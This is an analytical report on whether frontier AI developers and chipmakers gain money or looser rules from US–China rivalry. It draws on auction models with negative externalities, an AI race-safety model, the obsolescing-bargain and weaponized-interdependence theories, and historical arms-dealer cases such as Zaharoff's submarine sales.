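# Whether AI companies profit from rivalry between states

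## What it means for an AI company to profit from rivalry between states

In 2017, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman suggested raising money by selling artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) to the nuclear powers of the United Nations Security Council, according to a Wall Street Journal account that To Vima republished. OpenAI had no AGI to sell, and no sale followed. But the suggestion raises the question of whether an AI company can make money, or win contracts and easier rules, because governments fear each other.

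This report is mainly about frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. The report also covers their suppliers, especially Nvidia, the American company that designs the chips many of these models run on. The rivalry is mostly between the United States and China, though Russia, the Gulf monarchies and the European Union are also involved as possible buyers, investors or rule-makers.

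### Four strategies

Auctioning access means making rival governments bid for a technology, or pay to keep it from each other. udn's *AI技術險賣給中俄！OpenAI黑歷史曝光 阿莫戴出走催生Anthropic* relays reporting by The Atlantic on an idea OpenAI had in 2017. If that reporting is right, the idea grew into roughly this kind of auction, in which the United States, China and Russia would bid for rights to future AGI.

A company invokes the rival when it tells one government that a rival state will win unless the company gets money, contracts or lighter rules. In Brunswick Social Value Review's *A Race for the World* (2025), an OpenAI leader said about $175 billion in infrastructure money was waiting to be invested, and called the competition for it between US-backed and Chinese projects a "zero-sum game".

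Serving both sides means selling to, or taking money from, rival states, often through companies in those states. Nvidia supplies American AI companies. Shine's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* reported that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that it would be a shame to miss a Chinese AI market worth $50 billion in 2026.

In jurisdiction shopping, a company tries to win better rules from a government by offering to move or invest there, or by threatening to withdraw. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the draft AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave.

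There is no sharp line between these four strategies and the ordinary exporting and lobbying that large companies do, but in the four strategies the company's gain depends on one state's fear of another. A rough test is whether the company would still get the money or the rule it wanted if the rival state disappeared or became an ally.

Through its OpenAI for Countries programme, OpenAI helps governments build their own AI infrastructure. *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities* (Schwartz, 2025) mentions a customised ChatGPT for health services as one possible product. A health ministry might well buy that in a world without China, so the sale is an ordinary export. However, *OpenAI pivots to provider of ‘democratic AI’ in face of ‘autocratic AI’* (Hersey, 2025) reports that at a briefing in Paris in February 2025, OpenAI's staff offered governments "democratic AI"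 as the alternative to "autocratic AI", a pitch that works only if there is an autocratic rival.

The two kinds of argument can appear within a few lines of each other. OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) mentions hundreds of proposed sites in more than 20 US states for Stargate, the company's data-centre programme. US states that compete for a site want jobs and tax revenue, and Ohio does not see a data centre in Texas as a threat. The same document then notes that China approved ten new nuclear reactors in the previous year, which makes the case for building by appealing to rivalry with China.

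Huang's remarks in May 2025 split in the same way. He said that sales to China would bring tax revenue and jobs to the United States, an argument that would apply equally to sales to Canada. He also said that American restrictions had given Chinese chipmakers "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster, which matters only to listeners who worry about Chinese chips.

Cases can pass the check to different degrees. Altman's remark about Europe passes it weakly, if at all. European governments worry about falling behind, which gives a threat to withdraw some of its force, but they do not expect an American attack.

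### Why the incentive exists

OpenAI has written that its research led it to realise in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for the computing power to build AGI. At the time, it was a non-profit funded by donations.

Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet (Google's parent), the four largest operators of data centres, spent $207 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier, and their total for 2026 may reach $740 billion, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Over the same twelve months, the combined quarterly free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon (what is left after running costs and investment) fell from $36.4 billion to minus $45.2 billion. Bank of America thinks that spending by the big cloud companies could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, as LaC News24's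 *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports. Independent developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from such companies and so help to pay for this investment. They therefore have reason to consider every large source of money, and states and their investment funds are among the largest.

States are still small customers, though. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the US Defense Department raised its AI budget request from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. It also puts the contracts of Palantir, a data-analysis company, at up to $10 billion, and a 2022 deal with Scale AI, which prepares training data, at $249 million. In mid-2025 the department announced agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The "up to" figures are ceilings, and the department may spend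 less. The entire $1.8 billion request is about a quarter of one per cent of what the four data-centre operators may spend in 2026.

So military sales are probably not the main source of profit, at least not yet. States matter more for what else they can permit or pay for. They decide which chips may cross a border, which foreign investors may buy in, and which safety rules a new model must meet. Some also act as hosts and funders. The first pilot of OpenAI for Countries is in the United Arab Emirates, which has the capital for multibillion-dollar data centres. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the audience Schwartz reported on that OpenAI would provide the engine and the countries the steering.

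Fear plays a part because many officials see AI as a source of military power. Transformer describes three ideas that spread in American policy circles after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead that no rival could undo. An official who believes all three will treat second place as close to defeat, and will pay a lot or waive a lot of rules to avoid it. President Trump expressed the belief in September 2026 as "whoever wins AI, wins", quoted in The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026).

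When a state acquires a technology that makes its rival less secure, economists would call the rival's loss of security a negative externality, meaning harm that one party's purchase does to another. A seller may be able to charge a state for sparing it that harm. This can work even if the technology would not make the state less secure, as long as the people who sign the contracts believe it would.

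### What states can do in return

Governments also have ways to punish a company that plays them off against each other, or to make the game unnecessary.

Export controls are laws that ban the sale of goods, software or technology abroad or require a licence for it. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022. The controls have gaps. The Straits Times describes prosecutions for smuggling and complaints from US lawmakers that Chinese firms rent computing power in third countries. Export controls can also apply to AI models. According to Inc. Russia's summary of a report by The Information, the US government imposed export restrictions on Anthropic in June 2026 over possible vulnerabilities in its Fable model, and the company temporarily closed access to it. The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*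 notes that Beijing is reportedly considering tighter controls on exports of China's most advanced models.

Investment screening is a government's review of foreign purchases of domestic companies, or of stakes in them. The government can forbid a deal, attach conditions or order the parties to undo it. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment, a body of several departments, does this on national-security grounds. Some governments also screen their own investors' funding of a rival's industry. A developer that hopes to take capital from both sides of a rivalry has to pass one or both kinds of screening.

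Anthropic sued the Trump administration in 2026 after being shut out of Pentagon business in a dispute over the use of AI in war, while OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon for classified work. *Three Labs With a Plan and a Memorandum*, a commentary on a later White House memorandum on AI, gives a hostile reading of the document, interpreting it as an attempt to make Anthropic's exclusion permanent.

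Subsidy covers grants, cheap loans, land and electricity. A government can use it to tie a company to itself, or so that the company doesn't need to look for money abroad. China does this on a large scale. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan of investment. Companies also ask for subsidies, among other things, when they invoke a rival state, so a payment that serves the government's purposes can also be a company's gain from rivalry.

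A state becomes an owner by buying shares, directly or through a sovereign wealth fund (an investment fund that a state owns), and gets a vote, a share of the profits or both. The philosopher Bostrom has sketched an AGI company in which foreign governments, including strategic rivals, may buy shares up to a limit, such as 20% for any one country. In this scheme, unlike an auction, no buyer pays to shut another out, so fear adds much less to the price.

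These instruments affect companies differently, and a measure that stops one company from profiting can be one that another has lobbied for. Huang said that export controls had forced Nvidia to write off "multiple billions of dollars", while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants tighter chip controls.

### Four questions for each case

Judging whether a company has profited from rivalry requires knowing what it intended, did, and gained, and who or what stopped it.

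Conduct is the easiest to establish, because contracts, lobbying disclosures and speeches leave public traces. For example, the day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling him that America must win "the AI War". A plan that executives only talked about belongs under intent.

A contract or a changed rule counts as a gain only if there is some reason to think the company would not have got it anyway. Transformer reports that Palantir and Scale AI warned Washington about China and won large defence contracts in the same years. This is equally consistent with the warnings having worked and with the Pentagon having made up its own mind, since China's government had announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. Testimony from the officials who awarded the contracts and a comparison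 with suppliers that never mentioned China would help to settle the question.

The obstacle may be employees who threaten to leave, investors who prefer another plan, a company's own board or charter, or a state. An objection can stop a company only if it comes before the company has lost interest.

Claims about intent need strong evidence, but they usually rest on the weakest kind. The strongest evidence is emails and memos from the time, especially if their writers did not expect outsiders to see them. Recollections are weaker. The Wall Street Journal's account of 2017, for example, relies on interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and with people close to their leaders, and the two companies are now bitter competitors.

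Public statements are even weaker evidence of motive, because a company can issue the same warning about China out of sincere concern or to help its sales. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI and that America should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Chinese developers give away open-weight models that anyone can download and run, so rules that slow those developers protect Anthropic's sales. But a company that truly feared an authoritarian lead in AI would publish the same argument. The same people may have both motives and may not know how much each one influences them.

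Statements that go against the speaker's own interests help a little in judging motives. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* describes what the heads of the big companies asked of Washington in the summer of 2026, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 had come close to the best American ones. Huang wanted support for open models, and Nvidia can sell chips to whoever runs them. Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests, and tighter controls on chips and on distillation, the copying of a model's abilities by training another on its outputs. Each request suited the business of the man who made it, so it is weak evidence of his motives. OpenAI sells closed models but signed Huang's letter in favour of open ones. This is slightly better evidence of conviction, though signing a letter takes little effort.

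Even an apparent sacrifice can arouse suspicion. In September 2026, Amodei called in a letter for AI companies to slow down. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, which also has a side in the rivalry, presented the letter as a way to protect the American lead.

Several scholars go further and treat the whole story of a race as a tool. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and AI firms use national-security language to hold off regulation. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the argument that many promoters of the race story "stand to benefit from it directly". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that "US-associated actors" built and spread nearly all of the race story. He also co-wrote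 the study behind Transformer's article, so his finding and that article should not count as independent evidence. This work shows fairly well who benefits from the story, which is a reason to suspect a motive but not proof of one.

Finding out whether the warnings were accurate would not settle the question of intent either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that a China that is not racing today may feel compelled to start if the race story takes hold. A claim that was mostly salesmanship when an executive made it could then come true. Where no private record survives, nobody outside the company knows the intent, so the case has to rest on what the company did and what it got.

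## When a seller gains from the fear between two buyers

A seller normally earns money only from the people who buy. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) works out the most profitable way to sell one object when a sale to one buyer harms the others. It shows that the seller can also collect from buyers who receive nothing, and sometimes earns most by selling to nobody. Its opening example is Ukraine, which received large payments from the United States and Russia as it gave up its Soviet missiles, but the mathematics also applies to a patent that rival firms want. The idea discussed at OpenAI in 2017 relied on the mathematics applying to an AI system that rival governments want, and whether it does depends on several assumptions.

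### How the auction works

One seller owns one indivisible object. If buyer $i$ gets it, buyer $i$ gains $\pi_i$ and buyer $j$ loses $\alpha_{ij}$, the negative externality. This loss depends on both who gets the object and who suffers, so a state can fear one rival's purchase far more than another's. If the seller keeps the object, everyone's payoff is zero.

The seller announces its rules, and each buyer accepts or refuses them. A buyer who refuses pays nothing, but refusing does not protect it from the harm, because buyers cannot "escape to the moon". The seller builds its threat on this: if one buyer refuses, the object goes to whichever other buyer it fears most. Write $\alpha^i$ for the harm that buyer $i$ would then suffer. The seller's highest possible revenue is

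$$R = \sum_i \alpha^i + \max\Big\{0,\ \max_i \Big(\pi_i - \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_{ij}\Big)\Big\}$$

leaving aside a tiny discount that makes accepting strictly better than refusing.

The first part of the seller's revenue is the sum, over all buyers, of the harm each buyer fears most. The second part is what the best sale would add, which is the winner's gain minus the harm to all the other buyers. If this difference is negative for every possible winner, the seller does best to keep the object and collect only the first part.

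### Two states and one technology

Suppose two states each value a technology at 10 and each lose 30 if the rival has it. The seller tells each state that if it refuses to pay, the seller will supply its rival. A state that refuses therefore ends up at −30, so it will accept any deal that leaves it better off than that.

If the seller supplies neither state, each stays at 0 instead of falling to −30, so each will pay 30. If it supplies only one, that state gains 10 and avoids the loss of 30, so it will pay 40, while the other loses 30 and pays nothing. If it supplies both, each gains 10 from having the technology but loses 30 because its rival has it too, which leaves each at −20. Refusing would leave a state at −30, so each will pay only 10.

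| The seller supplies | State A pays | State B pays | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither state | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| state A only | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| both states | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The formula gives the same maximum: 30 + 30 + max{0, 10 − 30} = 60. The last row extends the model, since Jehiel and colleagues allow only one object and one winner. For any value $\pi$ and harm $\alpha$, the three rows come to $2\alpha$, $\pi + \alpha$ and $2\pi$. So the seller earns most by supplying neither state when the harm exceeds the value, and by supplying both when the value exceeds the harm. Revenue from supplying only one always falls in between.

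Two governments would together pay 60 for nothing to happen because each does better by accepting the seller's offer, whatever the other does. If both refused, the seller would keep the technology and both would stay at 0. But if A expects B to refuse, A can accept and get the technology for slightly less than the 10 it is worth. If A expects B to accept, refusing leaves A at −30 and accepting leaves it slightly above −30. B reasons in the same way, so both accept. The seller has designed a prisoner's dilemma and profits from it, and each state ends up about as badly off as if its rival had the technology.

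The figures depend heavily on the assumption that the rival's copy does the same harm whether or not a state has its own. Suppose instead that owning the technology deters the rival, so that the harm falls from 30 to $h$ when both states have it. Each state would then pay 40 − $h$, and supplying both would bring in more than 60 whenever $h$ is below 10. A seller therefore has a reason to sell to both if it can persuade each government that owning the technology will protect it.

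In *War profiteering*, Vesperoni (2014) reached a similar result for an arms dealer facing two sides in a conflict over resources. In his model, a side's share grows with its weapons, and selling to both sides is always the dealer's best choice if the two shares always add up to the whole. Weapons then only move resources from one side to the other, whereas in the example above every sale destroys more value than it creates. It isn't clear which of these describes AI. A model creates value for both governments if it helps them run their hospitals, but probably not if it helps them break into each other's power grids.

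Governments also don't tell sellers how much they want a technology or what they would do with it. Jehiel and colleagues worked through a case with two buyers. Each buyer's value for the technology, and the harm it would do to the other, can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and only that buyer knows them. The seller does best to sell only if the higher value is above 3/4, compared with 1/2 if there were no harm. Each buyer pays at least 3/8, even one with no chance of winning, and expected revenue is about 1.11, compared with about 0.42 from the best auction without the harm. Because of the secrecy, the seller can't tell a harmless buyer from a dangerous one, and sometimes sells when everyone together would be better off if it didn't.

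### How far AI companies fit

The seller must convince both states that it will carry out its threats and that it won't demand more once they pay. After both have paid 30, it still has the technology, and it could demand another 30 from A for not giving it to B. States that foresee this won't pay the first time. Jehiel and colleagues assume that the seller can bind itself, and they admit that its income depends on threats it may not want to carry out when the time comes. Ukraine could make its promise credible by dismantling its missiles, but an AI company that deleted a model would still have researchers who know how to train another.

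A threat to supply a rival is also hard to believe when the company's home state can forbid the sale. The foreign government might not see the company as independent, either. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites research by Xiao which found that Chinese military researchers, writing about the Go-playing program AlphaGo, treated the abilities of its developer, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, as an extension of American state power. A government that thinks this way believes its rival already has the technology, so it has no reason to pay the company to withhold it.

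The model has one seller, but frontier AI has several. The magazine Prospect quotes the 2026 AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, as finding that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". This may be an overstatement, since a gap on benchmarks can open again with the next release. But a state that pays one company not to supply its rival gets little for its money if the rival can buy something nearly as good elsewhere. If such an alternative cuts the extra harm an American seller can threaten from 30 to 5, while the value stays at 10, the company earns 10 in total by withholding and 20 by supplying both states, so it does better as an ordinary exporter.

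Exclusivity is also hard to guarantee, because software costs almost nothing to copy. A state that paid 40 to be the only owner would have to trust the company not to sell a second copy, and the company would have to trust the state not to leak the first. Renting out access over the internet solves part of this, because the company keeps the model on its own machines. It can then cut a customer off, whereas an arms dealer can't stop a customer from using a rifle already delivered. Because the company can revoke access, the threat also continues after the first payment. A government that expects this may insist on holding the model itself.

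The assumption that fails most clearly is that buyers can only accept or refuse, because a government can also ban a sale and sometimes seize what it wants. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, describes how the Pentagon accepted limits on its use of Anthropic's models in 2025 and asked to reopen the terms in early 2026, some months before Washington's temporary export controls on the company. In the example, suppose A is the home state and the political trouble from banning sales to B would be as bad for it as losing 2. A will then pay up to 10 for the technology and at most 2 for the company not to sell to B, or 12 in all. B might still offer 30 to keep the technology from A, but the company can't deliver that if A can compel it to sell, so most of the 60 depended on neither state being able to coerce the seller.

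### Buyers who stay away

With only two buyers, a state gains nothing by staying out of the bidding alone, because its rival then gets the technology. With three or more, it may gain a lot, at least in an ordinary auction where the highest bidder wins. *Strategic Nonparticipation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1996) showed that a buyer's mere presence can frighten another into bidding high, and that both likely winners and likely losers can do better by staying out.

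Suppose three states, A, B and C, each value a technology at 10. A and C are bitter rivals. A would lose 30 if C got it, and C would lose 25 if A did. They fear B less, so if B got it, A would lose 8 and C would lose 4. B would lose 5 if A got it and 6 if C did. If all three bid, A wins but has to beat C, which will pay up to 10 + 25 = 35, so A ends at 10 − 35 = −25. If A stays out, C no longer fears that A will win, and will pay only up to 10 + 4 = 14 to keep the technology from B. B will pay up to 10 + 6 = 16, so B wins and A loses only 8.

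Withdrawing works only if the other bidders know that A is really out. A company can show this by missing a deadline or declining to pay an entry fee. Jehiel and Moldovanu mention the French food company BSN, which withdrew from a fight over the mineral-water firm Perrier by selling its shares to Nestlé, a rival it feared less than the other bidder. A government might pass a law against buying, though legislatures can repeal laws. Withdrawing also fails if the seller has the full powers of the earlier model, because the seller would then respond by handing the technology to C.

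The same paper describes a free-riding problem. Two firms have no use for an invention but would suffer if a third firm got it. Each is willing to buy the invention just to keep it from the third firm, but would much rather the other paid. Allied governments could face the same problem if they feared that an AI company would sell to China. Japan and Germany might both hope that the United States would pay the company to refuse.

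In the two-state example, an agreement not to buy at all would save the rivals 60. But the seller and B could then secretly trade at a price of 5 and both gain, so the agreement tempts each side to break it. Jehiel and Moldovanu prove that every agreement is open to this kind of defection unless one buyer's value is at least as great as the total harm to the others. Here the value is only 10 and the harm is 30. The proof leaves out penalties from outside the auction, however, so governments that can verify and punish a breach may be able to enforce an agreement. In the case of Ukraine, Jehiel and colleagues thought some agreement between Washington and Moscow likely. *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms*, a later survey by Jehiel and Moldovanu (2005), extends the analysis to auctions of several objects, which is closer to how companies sell AI.

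### Enmity and the risk of disaster

In the auction, the seller earns income from the harm between buyers, and the worst outcome is a transfer of money. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines the same kind of hostility among the people building the technology, where it can cause an accident.

In their model, $n$ teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. When $\mu$ is low, capability matters little, and a team can overtake almost any other by choosing a lower $s$.

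A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-e$ if another team succeeds, where $e$ is the level of enmity. At $e=0$ a team doesn't care who wins, and at $e=1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The effect of enmity is easiest to see when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability $1/n$. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning rather than losing is worth $s - s(1-e) = se$, so the expected gain is $\varepsilon se/\mu$. The cut also adds a chance $\varepsilon$ of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of $\varepsilon/n$. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at $s = \mu/(en)$, so doubling the enmity halves the safety level.

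Armstrong and colleagues also solved their model of the race for teams that know only their own capability $x$, and for teams that know everyone's. In the second case, the leader's safety depends on its lead $\Delta$ over the runner-up.

| What the teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Risk of disaster at low $\mu$ | Risk at higher $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $\frac{\mu}{en}$ | $1-\frac{\mu}{en}$, if $\mu<en$ | 0 |
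| Their own capability | $\frac{x}{en-e+1}$ | $1-\frac{n\mu}{(n+1)(en-e+1)}$, if $\mu<en-e+1$ | $\frac{(en-e+1)^n}{(n+1)\mu^n}$ |
| Everyone's capability | $\frac{\Delta}{e}$ | $1-\frac{\mu}{e(n+1)}$, if $\mu<e$ | $1-\frac{\mu}{e(n+1)}+\frac{(\mu-e)^{n+1}}{e(n+1)\mu^n}$ |

With two teams and $\mu = 0.5$, these formulas give the following risks:

| Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
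|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 73% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |

These results are not forecasts, because the model assumes that the first AI decides everything, that every team feels the same enmity and that safety always reduces speed. But in all three columns, teams take more risk the more they hate to lose. Knowledge also increases the risk, since teams that know nothing are always the safest.

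A company that convinces a government that losing to China would be a catastrophe raises both $e$ and the harm $\alpha$ that the government will pay to avoid. If the company adds that Chinese laboratories are only months behind, it supplies the kind of information that tends to make the race more dangerous. A company paid to sell to nobody might slow a race, but companies that invoke a rival usually want to build faster or with fewer rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites OpenAI, which argued to the US government that rules made by individual American states could weaken national security and proposed a voluntary federal partnership instead.

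Recent formal work has refined the race but often has states as the players, with no company in between. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a country's security is its own AI capability minus the rival's, multiplied by a rivalry coefficient $\psi$:

$$U^i = m^i - \psi\, m^j$$

Both countries then cut their effort on alignment (making AI do what its developers intend) to the lowest workable level. This follows almost directly from the formula, which includes no benefit to a country from avoiding an accident. Armstrong and colleagues do count disasters as a loss, so the teams in their model sometimes choose full safety.

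*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause, and calculates the costs at which pausing is in a state's own interest. One possible outcome is a "safe loss", in which the rival wins but the losing state stays safe and may still share some benefits. A seller who equates second place with ruin denies that this outcome exists. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) maps how each nation's view of the other's AI power drives its own build-up, but does not quantify the effect. A model of these races that included a profit-seeking seller able to influence $\psi$ or $e$ would be more useful for judging AI companies.

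### Leverage before and after the money is spent

The auction assumes that a company's bargaining position stays the same. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how it weakens. A foreign mining or oil company gets generous terms while a government is trying to attract it. Once the company has dug a mine, it can't move it, and the government raises taxes, rewrites the contract or nationalises the site. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain.

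Suppose a data centre costs 10 to build and will bring in 14. If the company leaves after building it, it can recover 3 by selling the equipment. Before construction, the host government can take at most 4, or the company won't build. Afterwards, the company will stay as long as it keeps more than 3, so the government can take nearly 11. A careful company will therefore ask for guarantees before building, or build in stages.

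The theory predicts that an AI company's threats to go elsewhere work best before construction starts, and that a state which has paid for a site will later ask for more than the contract gives it, such as computing time or a say in who uses the machines. The company should lose bargaining power more slowly than a mining company would, because AI chips become outdated within a few years and a host that demands too much may not get the next generation. A developer that only sells access to its models has less to lose in any one country and can switch the service off.

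A company can leave a host country more easily than its home country. The timing of the Pentagon's attempt to reopen its terms with Anthropic resembles an obsolescing bargain, in which a host government demands better terms once a company has made an investment it can't easily move, such as a mine. But Anthropic had made no comparable investment in its work with the Pentagon, and a new view of what the military needed would explain the request just as well.

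### Companies as hubs

Success in the market may even increase the state's power. As Farrell and Newman (2019) explain in *Weaponized Interdependence*, global networks of money and information tend to concentrate in a few hubs, because users gain by joining the network that everyone else uses. Companies build the hubs for profit, but states with legal authority over the hubs can use them to read the information that passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to cut off an adversary, which they call the chokepoint effect.

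To gather information through a network hub or shut other countries out of it, a state needs jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that let it give the necessary orders. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could get information from internet companies but lacked the institutions to make them shut other countries out. In bank messaging, it could do both as long as its allies agreed.

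The history of SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks arrange international payments, is a warning to companies that hope to stay neutral. American and European banks founded it in 1973 and put its headquarters near Brussels to keep it out of the rivalry between New York and London as financial centres. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and its success had made it a tool for governments. Its neutral location meant that several governments had to cooperate to use it, but did not stop them from doing so. An AI company that moved to a small, friendly country would probably face the same problem once large states depended on it.

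The theory predicts that the more foreign customers rely on an American AI company, the more useful it becomes to Washington as a means of pressure. Foreign customers already depend heavily on American cloud services, on which many models run. Prospect cites a Canadian report that three American companies control 85 per cent of Canada's cloud resources and nearly 70 per cent of those in most nations. A company that hosts a model can also see much of what its users type, which makes the panopticon effect possible. Export controls also give Washington the legal power to cut customers off, which it lacked with the internet.

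Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the term broadly enough to include companies acting in their own interest, since any "actor" may exploit its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. A dominant chipmaker could make governments compete for scarce supplies, but it holds that advantage over foreign governments only while its home state lets it choose its customers.

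Other states also respond. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the world's submarine cables, and Germany tried to escape by developing wireless. Farrell and Newman write in *The Weaponized World Economy* (2025) that other powers can now exploit chokepoints of their own. In another essay that year, they warned Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI that they could lose access abroad by getting close to President Trump. Each time Washington uses an American AI company as a chokepoint, foreign governments have another reason to fund its competitors, and the company bears much of the cost in lost sales.

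## Arms makers and nuclear suppliers that sold to rival states

Private firms had been selling weapons to rival governments for a century before Ukraine gave up its missiles, the example Jehiel and colleagues used to introduce their auction model. The best-known arms salesman was Basil Zaharoff, a Greek born in the Ottoman Empire, who worked for the Swedish industrialist Thorsten Nordenfelt and later for the British firm Vickers.

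### Submarines for Greece and the Ottoman Empire

In the popular version of Zaharoff's most famous deal, which The Vintage News (2017) repeats, he persuaded Greece to buy a steam-powered submarine that the major navies didn't want. He then warned the Turks about it and sold them two. After that he warned the Russians about the danger in the Black Sea, and they bought two as well.

The sales to Greece and the Ottomans did happen, in that order. According to the blog Greek War Equipment (2009), work on the first boat began in Stockholm in 1882, 39 foreign dignitaries watched a demonstration at Landskrona, Sweden, in September 1885, and Greece bought the boat in 1886. The first of the two Ottoman boats, the Abdül Hamid, was launched in September 1886 and joined the fleet in March 1888. The Russian part of the story is mostly wrong. Russia agreed to take one boat but refused to pay for it after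 it ran aground off Jutland on the way there in 1888.

Fear of Greece may well have prompted the Ottoman order, but we can't tell from the dates what Zaharoff told anyone. The Sultan was modernising his forces anyway, and the submarine was no secret after Landskrona. Mike Dash History's *The Mysterious Mr Zedzed* (2012), which reconstructs Zaharoff's life from official records and newspapers of the time, warns of a "jungle of disinformation" around him. His sales talk would show his intent, but there is less evidence for it than for any other part of the story.

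The seller gained three sales of a bad submarine. The US Navy thought the boat capable of "dangerous and eccentric movements". The Abdül Hamid was the first submarine to fire a torpedo under water, but the Ottomans got little use out of it before they scrapped it in 1910. No government seems to have tried to stop the sales.

Zaharoff took sides among his customers in later life. The Turkish study *Dünya Silah Sanayisini Şekillendiren Bir Osmanlı Rumu* describes how he helped finance Greece's entry into the First World War and its attempt to capture İzmir from the Turks. Catsiapis (2015), in *Sir Basil Zaharoff (1849-1936) Le Mystérieux Grec-Ottoman*, presents him as serving Greece and France while making money for himself.

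### The naval scare of 1909

H. H. Mulliner ran Coventry Ordnance Works, a British maker of heavy naval guns and their mountings. Three shipbuilders had set it up in 1905. John Brown owned half, and Cammell Laird and Fairfield owned a quarter each. Vickers and Armstrong already had most of the navy's business, and Coventry was short of orders.

From 1906 Mulliner warned the Admiralty that Krupp, the largest German arms maker, was greatly expanding its capacity to make guns and mountings. Mountings took so long to make that they limited how fast a country could finish a battleship, so a country with plenty of them could build faster than its published programme suggested. Mulliner repeated the warning to ministers in March 1909. Later that month the government told Parliament that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts, the newest and most powerful type of warship, by the spring of 1912.

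Mulliner was roughly right about the factories. Krupp had expanded, and the German navy had promised contracts for two ships before its parliament voted the money. But in the spring of 1912, Germany had nine dreadnoughts in service, including battlecruisers. Mulliner, like British admirals and ministers, had wrongly assumed that Germany would use all its capacity.

Britain ordered eight of the ships in 1909, twice as many as it had first planned. Coventry's three owners built none of the hulls. However, New Zealand and Australia each responded to the scare by paying for a battlecruiser, and two of the owners, Fairfield and John Brown, built one each. Those two orders probably would not have been placed without the scare, so they count as a gain from rivalry.

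It is less clear that they resulted from Mulliner's warnings. The admirals on the navy's board had their own intelligence about Germany and were already asking for six ships by January 1909, weeks before he spoke to ministers. Mulliner lost his post at Coventry the same year and complained in public that the Admiralty had punished him for his warnings. His successor, Rear-Admiral Reginald Bacon, had been in charge of the navy's guns until then. Coventry won more naval work under Bacon, and his friends in the Admiralty may have helped the firm more than Mulliner's warning about Krupp did.

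### The Nye Committee and the historians' objection

People who blamed the First World War on arms makers often cited the scare of 1909. Boston Public Library's *Historic Congressional Committee Hearings and Reports* traces the US Senate's inquiry of 1934–36 to disillusionment with the war and distrust of bankers and "merchants of death". Senator Gerald Nye, a Republican from North Dakota, led the inquiry.

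The committee could demand companies' private letters, which gave it the kind of evidence about intent that is missing for Zaharoff's submarines. In 1928, an executive of the American submarine builder Electric Boat complained in a letter to Vickers that the State Department had held up arms orders from Peru by getting Peru to restore relations with Chile. The letter is unusually direct evidence that a company's sales depended on two states staying enemies. The committee also found that Electric Boat had paid Zaharoff commissions on submarine sales.

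The U.S. Senate's *Report of the Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry* (1936) found that almost no American munitions companies made only military goods. Large suppliers such as General Motors and Westinghouse sold mainly to civilians, as AI companies do today. The committee found that companies had bribed foreign officials and sold to both sides of disputes. It did not find that arms makers alone had started any war, but it thought leaving them free to frighten nations into arming was dangerous. It also found that the War and Navy Departments had encouraged companies to sell abroad so they would still be in business when the next war came.

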